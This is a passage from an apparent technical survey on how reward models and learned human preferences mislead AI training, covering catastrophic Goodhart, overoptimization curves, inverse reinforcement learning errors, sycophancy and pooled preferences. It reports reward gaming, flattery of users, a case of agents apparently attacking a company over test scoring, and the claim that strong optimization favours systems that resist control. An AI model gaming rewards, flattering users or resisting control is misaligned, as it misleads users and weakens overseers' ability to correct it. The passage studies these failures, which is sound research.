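When the error and the true value have equal variances, on average half of a high score comes from error. A system with perfect information would have found an option worth about 3.2, so the noise reduces the possible gain by 29%. This is the hiring example with a correlation of 0.71 between test and ability instead of 0.9. The percentage lost is the same for any number of options, so with a million options the system gets about 3.4 out of a possible 4.9. In this case, more optimization always raises the expected value of the chosen option, though that value stays below the option's score.

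The outcome is very different if errors are rare but enormous. Suppose the proxy scores 99% of options exactly right. The other 1% get an error of at least 1,000, whose size follows a power law and is independent of the option's true utility. The table compares the expected true utility of the top-scoring option under the two kinds of error.

| Number of options | Perfect information | Normal error | Rare, enormous errors |
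|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With ten options, the proxy with rare errors is better, because there is usually no faulty option to pick. With 1,000 options, about ten are faulty, and the system picks the one with the largest error, which is no better than a random choice. A developer who tested both proxies on small sets of options would choose the wrong one.

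Still, errors that are independent of true utility can't make the expected result worse than a random choice. Between two options with the same error, the one with higher true utility is always more likely to be selected. Optimization can do worse than a random choice only if the errors tend to favour bad options.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers who use RLHF don't let the system simply search for the highest score. They usually penalize it for departing from the original model, so that training maximizes

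E[U] − λ·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here measures how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved. Its unit in this work is usually the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. For comparison, picking the best of n answers moves the distribution by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 0.19 for two answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

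*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that keeping a model close to the original, which is meant to keep it where the reward model is reliable, can fail to do so if the reward is *heavy-tailed*. A reward U is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if e^(tx)·P(U > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, another model can have an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the original is as close to zero as you like.

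Such a model behaves exactly like the original nearly all the time, but very occasionally produces an output with an extreme reward. Suppose the original model's chance of a reward above t is t⁻³ for any t above 1, and a new model raises this chance to 10/t for one large value of t. The average reward then rises by about 15, whichever t we choose, but the KL divergence gets smaller and smaller:

| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
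|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the rewards had the same standard deviation but followed a normal distribution, the same rise would cost at least 150 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility is not heavy-tailed, a model whose KL divergence from the original is close to zero must have nearly the same true utility as the original. Combined with the first theorem, this means the proxy reward can be enormous while the model is no better than before training. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means only that optimization achieves nothing.

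With light-tailed errors, the penalty works much better. The model that maximizes the penalized reward follows the Boltzmann rule, multiplying the original probability of each output by exp(U/λ). Because U = V + X, this factor equals exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ). If V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. Weakening the penalty therefore raises true utility just as it would without error, and the error only adds KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero, provided that V has no upper limit. If X is heavy-tailed, this argument fails because the average of exp(X/λ) is infinite.

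Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the errors to be zero on average at every level of true utility. Kwa and colleagues imagine that V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad options, but has a normal error with a variance of 4 for the mediocre ones, those with V between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors. The true utility of what the system picks never gets beyond about 1, however high the score. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

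The problem also arises without KL divergence, such as when the system picks at random from all the options that score above some threshold, much as a *quantilizer* picks at random from a top-scoring fraction. If the error X is independent of true utility V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings expected true utility back to the average.

### How likely this is in training

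The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and KL divergence will more likely both grow large, so true utility could grow too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence. In their toy model, the system can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the exploits are extreme enough, they supply most of the average reward. The system then gains more reward by making them more extreme than it loses by lowering the quality of its normal answers.

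Capping the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a new error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading system with a capped reward would receive the same reward for a large gain as for an enormous one if both reached the cap.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores given by two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for random strings of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write, looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores also looked roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but were ambiguous for random tokens.

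A search for token strings with unusually high rewards turned up only very improbable ones. The best string was so improbable that a chat model using it 1% of the time would diverge from its original distribution by about 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. Picking the best of more than a million ordinary answers would produce the same divergence.

This is fairly good evidence that these two reward models weren't heavy-tailed enough for catastrophic Goodhart. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, since the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tail of the reward rather than the error, though they think a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error.

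### The overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, reports the best-known experiments on the subject. True utility did not keep rising as optimization got stronger. This is unexpected if reward models have light-tailed errors and such errors are harmless when independent.

Measuring true utility with people would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The labels contained no random flips, so any errors in the proxies came from limited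 data and limited size.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

- best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

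By the formulas, best-of-n selection reaches its peak at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at 1,400 answers (about 6.25 nats), the gain disappears at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers. So best-of-n selection can pass its peak in practice but would hardly ever lose its whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. That point is easier to reach, because each training step starts from the model that the last one produced, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

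Larger reward models had lower values of β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

The researchers also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model had less to gain from optimization, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, by contrast, larger networks sometimes did much worse on the true reward. Two sizes of language model are too few to establish whether larger ones are more prone to this problem.

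In these experiments, the KL penalty made training converge earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. Its effect was like that of stopping training early. The researchers warned that this finding might be sensitive to the training settings.

They attributed α partly to regressional Goodhart, in which some optimization selects for lucky errors, and the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theorems. They suspect that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike, so error and true utility aren't independent. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones did not.

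The shape of the curve matters more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

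*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes an analysis in which true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover as optimization increases, depending on which outputs the errors favour. For example, an error that raises every score equally does no harm.

### What more data can achieve

The 2022 experiments left open exactly how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive and test an answer. In their model, each possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the answers are relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no method can gain more than

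σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part of this bound that concerns data comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a system can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The highest of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

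More data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. If p is 1%, the bound is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons, 4.2σ for 300,000 and 4.7σ for 3 million. The formula also implies a rule of thumb that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization, or picking from about ten times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, which barely distinguishes the two. The larger proxies favoured the square root of log M more clearly. Gains proportional to M or to its square root fitted far worse.

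A repeat of the experiment added random noise that changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, mostly in close comparisons because the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model. The peak still grew in about the same way, although the fit was a little looser. In the theory, this kind of noise also leaves the growth rate unchanged and affects only the constant in front of it. Random errors at this level therefore seem to make data less useful without preventing a good proxy.

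These peaks are somewhat optimistic because Aouad and colleagues found the best n using the gold score, which a developer with only the proxy cannot do.

Their proof also suggests why overoptimization happens with real reward models. It uses a proxy that scores every answer at its expected true reward, given the data. An answer that nobody compared with another gets an average score, so a system has no reason to prefer it. With such a proxy, the expected true reward always equals the expected proxy reward, so stronger optimization can't lower it. Trained reward models, by contrast, sometimes give very high scores to outputs unlike any in their training data.

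### Tests against human ratings and checked answers

A gold reward model is itself trained on human judgements, and a proxy of the same kind may share its blind spots. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) instead used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Several people had rated each text, so one person's ratings could serve as the proxy and the average of the others' as the truth. They then used the Boltzmann rule to give more weight to texts with high proxy scores, and calculated how much the average human rating improved.

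For a small KL divergence d, they show the gain is approximately A√d + Bd. (d is the divergence itself, not its square root.) A depends on how closely the proxy tracks the human ratings, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries at d = 0.10, the average gain was 0.21 points, and the prediction was off by an average of 0.017, compared with 0.031 without the B term.

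Another forecast used only how much the ratings varied, assuming that a rater's errors are unrelated to quality as the other raters measure it. It was off by 0.088 for summaries and also did badly on translations, though it was only slightly worse for stories. Real rating errors, including those of the people who supply the "truth", evidently aren't always independent, as they are in the simple examples.

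But the optimization was very gentle. Its KL divergence was 0.10 nats, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. The ratings confirm that people see real gains from mild optimization and that these gains can start to level off, but they provide no evidence about a later collapse. Choi and colleagues also trained an actual language model, which achieved about half the gain that the idealized rule would have produced at the same KL divergence. A second reward model, rather than human raters, measured that gain.

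Tasks with known answers also remove the need for a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during reinforcement learning. Of 320 test questions, it went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Much of the damage came early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still only about 0.007 nats, so the model got worse while staying very close to where it started. This is a clear example, but it comes from a single model and a small test set. The reward's errors weren't random noise either, since the reward rose as the answers came to look more like a lawyer's work.

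Developers see milder versions of this in chatbots. Lambert describes training runs in which the reward model's scores look good but the improvements don't carry over to real use, and mentions stock phrases such as "Certainly!" as a typical symptom.

### From text to actions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from scored text. A bad summary does limited harm, so true utility probably has light tails in these experiments. Actions in the world can have much more extreme consequences, which makes a KL penalty less protective. The theorem that a model's true utility stays near its starting level requires light tails. If the losses from bad actions are heavy-tailed, the same construction that produced enormous rewards with almost no KL divergence also produces enormous losses. In the earlier table, a divergence of 0.0003 nats was enough to turn an action that the original model would practically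 never take into a 1-in-100,000 event. A company that ran a million sessions a day would see it about ten times a day.

Systems that act can also influence how they are scored. Gao and his colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the company Hugging Face seemed to have acted mainly out of an interest in how a test was scored. When a system can seek out or create errors in its score, those errors no longer behave like independent noise, and the number of labels behind the score is a poor guide to how far to trust it.

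Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the point at which optimization becomes harmful. They also argue that strong optimization tends to favour systems that resist control, because control rules out some high-scoring actions. Their first claim seems too pessimistic for text, since the 2022 formula correctly predicted scores far beyond the data used to fit it. But fitting that formula required a gold score, and nobody has one for the long-run effects of an agent's actions.

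## Wrong assumptions about how people reveal their preferences

Given enough comparisons, a reward model can learn the right preferences from labelers who often click the wrong button. More comparisons don't help if training relies on a wrong assumption about why people choose. Suppose someone asks about their brother's restaurant, and a frank answer deserves a score 1 point higher than a flattering one. Labelers enjoy flattery, though, and choose as if the flattering answer deserved an extra 1.5 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they pick the frank answer 38% of the time. A reward model trained on the assumption that these choices reflect only quality will score the frank answer half a point lower than the flattering one.

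The margin of error on this estimate is about 0.4 points after 100 comparisons, 0.04 after 10,000, and 0.004 after a million. The true difference is still 1 point in the other direction, so more data only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes the problem in general terms. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Let g be the real process that turns the person's true reward r\* into behaviour, and let f be the process the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner knows the behaviour g(r\*) exactly and settles on a reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r\*). If f is wrong, r̂ can be wrong even though it fits the data perfectly.

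### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both people's goals and their biases. They call the process that turns goals into behaviour a *planner*, and for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. A system therefore can't avoid making assumptions about people's biases just by learning them from the same behaviour.

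Take a man who sets his alarm for six every night and switches it off every morning. All of these explanations predict exactly what he does:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To set the alarm and then switch it off | Does whatever he wants most at that moment |
| Nothing in particular | Sets the alarm and switches it off regardless of what he wants |
| Not to do any of the things he does | Does whatever he wants least at that moment |
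| To get up early | Plans sensibly at night but is weak-willed at six |
| Not to get up early | Reverses his goal, then acts as in the row above |

Most of us would choose the fourth explanation. A helpful system that accepted it might move the alarm clock across the room, while one that accepted the first would leave him alone. Watching him for another year wouldn't reveal which explanation is right. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, the ambiguity remains even though the learner is assumed to know already what the person would do in every situation.

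Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Whatever the simplest explanation of the man's behaviour is, running its planner on its goal produces the behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn the behaviour into any of the first three explanations in the table. The programs for those three are therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest explanation. The last row is about as simple as the fourth, because it only adds two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what people want from the exact opposite.

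Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complicated than the silly ones. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person. If the sensible explanation needed 20 more bits than a silly one, it would be about a million times less likely under a standard simplicity prior. No further observation would change that ratio, because both explanations already fit perfectly.

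As with the other results about description length, someone could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation was shortest. People also infer one another's goals fairly well in daily life, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a lapse. A developer could ask a language model what the man wants, and it would probably say that he wants to get up. The theorem still holds, because trusting the usual human judgements about motives is itself a normative assumption. It may well be a good one, but its accuracy then matters a great deal.

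### How much a slightly wrong model costs

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters a lot whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

When actions can vary continuously, like the force on a steering wheel, a tiny error in the assumed model of human choice can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible human whose choice probabilities are as close to the model as you like, in every situation and for every possible reward, yet whose true reward differs from the inferred one by more than 70% of the largest possible distance between two rewards. This doesn't require unusual data, since every recorded action is the one this human was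 most likely to take.

The construction changes the human's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. These changes barely affect the overall distribution, much like the thin spike that Cross and colleagues added to a proxy, but the learner's estimate depends entirely on those actions. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice.

Their encouraging result assumes that the human and the model are both *strongly log-concave* in the reward's parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more attractive again. If θ\* is the true parameter and θ̂ the inferred one, then

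E[‖θ̂ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(human ‖ model)],

where c measures how strong the log-concavity is. The average on the right covers the situations the person actually gets into. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the typical error in the parameter is at most 0.2. Halving that guaranteed error would take a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The guarantee becomes much weaker when people plan far ahead. Suppose the learner has the wrong *discount factor* γ, which is the value of a reward one step from now as a fraction of its value today. Hong and colleagues bound the resulting divergence by

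2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̂ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ\*)).

With five actions and rewards of at most 1, mistaking 0.46 for 0.50 gives a bound of 1.5 nats on the divergence. Mistaking 0.95 for 0.99, an error of the same size, gives a bound of 800 nats, which is practically uninformative. The true divergence may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Hong and colleagues ran experiments with simulated people. Some were short-sighted or overestimated their control over a grid world, and others misjudged the engines' power in a spacecraft-landing game. The error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the error in the human model. The researchers also recorded ten real players of the landing game, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. The learner's estimate of where these players were trying to land steadily improved as its model of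 them moved from near-perfect play towards their actual behaviour.

These tests were fairly easy, because the learner had only one number to infer, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. The researchers also improved the model by mixing in the players' real behaviour, so every change made it more accurate. A developer who adds one known bias to a model but overlooks another can't be sure that the change makes the model more accurate.

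### Which assumptions tolerate mistakes

Skalse and Abate compare three standard models of how people act. The *optimality* model assumes that people always take a best action. The *Boltzmann* model, which underlies the Bradley–Terry formula, assumes that people choose noisily. The *causal entropy* model assumes that people maximize reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. The table shows which mistakes each model tolerates if the learner has unlimited data.

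| Assumed model | Mistakes that still lead to the right best course of action | Mistakes that still lead to the right ranking of all courses of action |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | A wrong value of β |
| Causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Optimality | None | None |

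The Boltzmann model is therefore the most robust of the three. Labelers can be biased in many ways, and a learner that uses this model will still identify the best answer as long as they choose it more often than any other. The learner gets the order wrong in the flattery example because labelers don't choose the best answer most often.

None of the models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that however small the mistake, there is some true reward for which the learner infers a reward almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct conclusions.

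A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to harmful recommendations when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose a person accepts a cost of 949.5 today for a benefit of 1,000 next year. With a discount factor of 0.950, the benefit is worth 950 today, so the person gains 0.5. A learner given the correct benefit but a discount factor of 0.949 will infer from the same choices that the cost is only 948.5. If someone then offers a benefit of 949 today at the same cost, the learner will recommend accepting it for a gain of 0.5, but the person would actually lose 0.5. The learner's estimate of the cost is off by only about 0.1%, but that error is larger than the 0.5 at stake in the decision.

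Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behaviour is generally safe from small errors. People who care very little about a choice are almost equally likely to pick either option. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time behaves almost the same as someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but they have opposite preferences.

They criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between parameters. That distance is small between a tiny reward and its negative, even though a system that maximized one would minimize the other. Their own measure depends on how rewards rank courses of action, regardless of scale. However, they require accuracy for every possible reward, and human preferences may not include the ones that cause trouble. They acknowledge that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, if developers could be sure not to rule out the true one. A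 small error in the human model can be disastrous, but the experiments so far give little sign that it usually is.

### Options the person didn't have

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the larger, cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

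Their main example is a robot that watches someone cross a grid containing lava. In this illustration, the person dislikes lava, at −0.2 per square, and long walks, at −0.1 per step. She knows of two 30-step paths, one crossing 10 squares of lava and the other 12, so she takes the first. The robot also knows of a shortcut with 20 steps and 5 squares of lava. It starts out undecided between whether she dislikes lava and walking by these amounts or likes them by the same amounts. It then updates with the Boltzmann formula, using β = 1.

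| Options the robot thinks she had | Probability that she dislikes lava, after one crossing | After five crossings |
|---|---|---|
| The two she really had | 60% | 88% |
| Those two and the shortcut | 22% | 0.2% |
| The path she took and the shortcut | 12% | Less than 0.01% |

In the last row, she seems to have chosen the longest and hottest path. The robot concludes that she loves lava and becomes more certain with each crossing. In the middle row, she seems to have rejected an even worse path, which weakens the false conclusion.

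Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on four grids. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options. When the robot's list contained all of her options plus a better one, regret averaged 0.23. When the list contained a better option but omitted some of hers, regret averaged 2.06 and once reached 24.7. The median was zero in both cases, so the robot usually did no harm, and a few very bad runs raised the average.

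The error sometimes helped. If the best option was available to the person, a robot that overestimated her alternatives did slightly better than one that knew her actual options, because choosing the best of many options is stronger evidence of what someone wants. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options. But that advice suits cases where people can find the best option. A very capable system would know of many options that never occurred to anyone, and it would be making a terrible mistake if it inferred that people don't want a cure for a disease because they haven't made one.

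RLHF is less prone to this error because the labeler sees both answers and the developers know what they were. The error matters more for systems that learn from demonstrations, purchases or clicks, where someone has to guess what the alternatives were.

### Means mistaken for ends

People also choose things for their consequences. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier kind of ice cream in the second.

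A common method of reward learning shows people short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. The paper supposes instead that people also count the future they expect after the clip ends. The *value* V\* of a state is the reward expected from there onwards, compared with the long-run average. Suppose two clips start in the same place and end one step later in different places. On this view, a person prefers the first clip because its last state has more value, but the method infers that that state has more reward. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, connecting all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant.

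A reward learned in this way can trap an agent at an intermediate goal, as in the paper's earlier example, where a long wait follows each visit to the terminal goal. The agent waits in a common state, which it leaves with a small probability ε at each step. The table uses ε = 1/1,000 and a reward of M = 100 at the terminal goal. Its last column shows a proxy that mixes 98% reward with 2% value.

| State | True reward | Value V\* | Proxy with 2% value |
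|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate goal | −1 | 98.8 | 1.0 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The intermediate goal is nearly as valuable as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. The proxy therefore gives 1.0 per step for staying there, compared with about 0.1 for returning to the terminal goal repeatedly. The true reward for staying is −1, the worst possible average. In this example, the best policy under the proxy switches to staying when value makes up just over 1% of the mixture. The paper's theorem is that any fixed share of value, however small, causes this switch if M is large enough and ε small enough.

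The failure happens because the environment keeps the agent from returning often to states with high reward, and lets it easily stay in a state that has high value but a reward well below average. The paper describes a real case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Researchers trained an agent on a learned reward that rose as the agent climbed, and it stayed on the top rung.

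A more serious, hypothetical example is an AI therapist that treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder and is rewarded based on professionals' choices between transcripts. The professionals favour sessions in which a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, because this is an early step towards recovery. A cured patient stops coming, so the system gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The provider would presumably notice and fix this fault, but the system might then repeat another intermediate step instead.

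The theorem about small amounts of value covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general version to future work. Rewarding progress isn't always harmful, either. Researchers have known since the 1990s how to reward an agent for approaching a goal without changing which policies are best. The agent loses the bonus when it retreats, so going back and forth earns nothing. A designer can include this correction when writing the reward by hand, but a reward model that has confused value with reward doesn't include it.

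### Raters who reward agreement and polish

In the therapist example, the raters judge well and the learner misunderstands them. Raters can also favour answers they would reject if they knew more. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when a correction threatens their identity or status. People say they want accuracy and honesty, but when they rate answers, they tend to favour those that feel right to them.

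Hiring professional raters doesn't solve this, because they increasingly have to judge work beyond their expertise. Kazeev and Phan point out that non-experts rely on fluency, confidence, length and surface plausibility. A model trained on non-experts' ratings learns to write legal or medical answers that sound right, whether or not an expert would accept them. The legal-reasoning model that added jargon as its accuracy fell seems to be an example, although its errors came from a flawed reward, not directly from human raters.

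Kazeev and Phan base their argument on other researchers' studies and don't run an experiment of their own. In one of those studies, Sharma and colleagues found that human raters and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Suppose a user is mistaken about something, and 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the mistake. The reward model then scores agreement 0.2 points higher than correction. Suppose also that the original model was equally likely to agree or correct, and that training follows the Boltzmann rule with a KL penalty of strength λ. With λ = 1, the trained model agrees 55% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it agrees 88% of the time, and with λ = 0.02 more than 99.9% of the time. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction, training with λ = 0.02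 would have produced a model that almost always corrected the user. When λ is small, the model's behavior therefore depends mostly on which answer the majority of raters prefer, as the results on the Boltzmann model suggest.

The best-known case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and the update's other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured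 sycophancy.

This failure was fairly mild because users noticed it at once and OpenAI could restore the previous version. Subtler flattery might raise ratings without anyone complaining. It could also change what users believe and want, and later ratings would then reflect those changes.

Kazeev and Phan would rather judge advice by its results, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers. They acknowledge that if patients take their medicine more reliably when they overestimate its benefits, a system that optimizes for recovery will learn to exaggerate them. They therefore treat honesty as a constraint that the system can't sacrifice for better outcomes.

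### Pooling people who disagree

The errors so far have concerned one person, or many people with the same bias. Developers usually combine choices from many people who want different things, then fit a single reward model to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the result a "mythical user", whose preferences best explain the pooled data but may not match any real person's. They ask whether serving this user at least gives real users high average utility.

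In this model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by β. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. The best possible distortion is 1. At a distortion of 5, users may get only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

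Pooling comparisons from users with different preferences can lead a reward model to score the worse answer higher. Suppose 30% of users give answer A a utility of 1 and answer B a utility of 0. The other 70% mildly prefer B, giving it 0.2 and A 0. Average utility is 0.30 for A and 0.14 for B, so A is better. The table shows which answer would get the higher score from a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons. The last column gives the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee when each user makes just one comparison, calculated with Gölz and colleagues' formula (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

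| β | Share of choices for A | Answer the reward model favours | Average utility | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | A | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 55% | A | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 49% | B | 0.14 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 38% | B | 0.14 | 5.00 |

The outcome gets worse as users choose more reliably. At β = 1, people with a mild preference often pick the answer they like less, and people with a strong preference do so less often, so the choices carry some information about how much people care. At β = 10, even the mild majority nearly always picks B, so the data look more like a vote in which everyone counts equally. High values of β are plausible. At β = 5, a user would pick a worthless answer over a perfect one about once in 150 times.

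Many comparisons from the same identified user would reveal the strength of that user's preferences. But if developers get one comparison from each of many anonymous people, recruiting more people doesn't help, because the lower bound already assumes unlimited comparisons.

Some methods do much better than others in the worst case. The distortion of RLHF is at least about β even without a KL penalty, and Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows with β². Limiting KL divergence from the original model, which developers do to prevent overoptimization, can make the pooling error much worse. The worst case then grows exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two answers in each comparison aren't drawn independently. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF.

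An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than fitting a single set of scores. Its distortion is about β/2 when β is large, which matches the lower bound, and this holds however tightly developers restrict the KL divergence. But it wouldn't help in the example above, because with only two answers it also picks whichever one wins more comparisons.

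These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't measure how much utility real chatbots lose through pooling. They also assume that a utility of 0.5 means the same for one person as for another. Average utility is undefined without some assumption of this kind, so developers have to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's before anyone can say how well a system has learned those wishes.

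## Errors that accumulate as people and AI systems change each other

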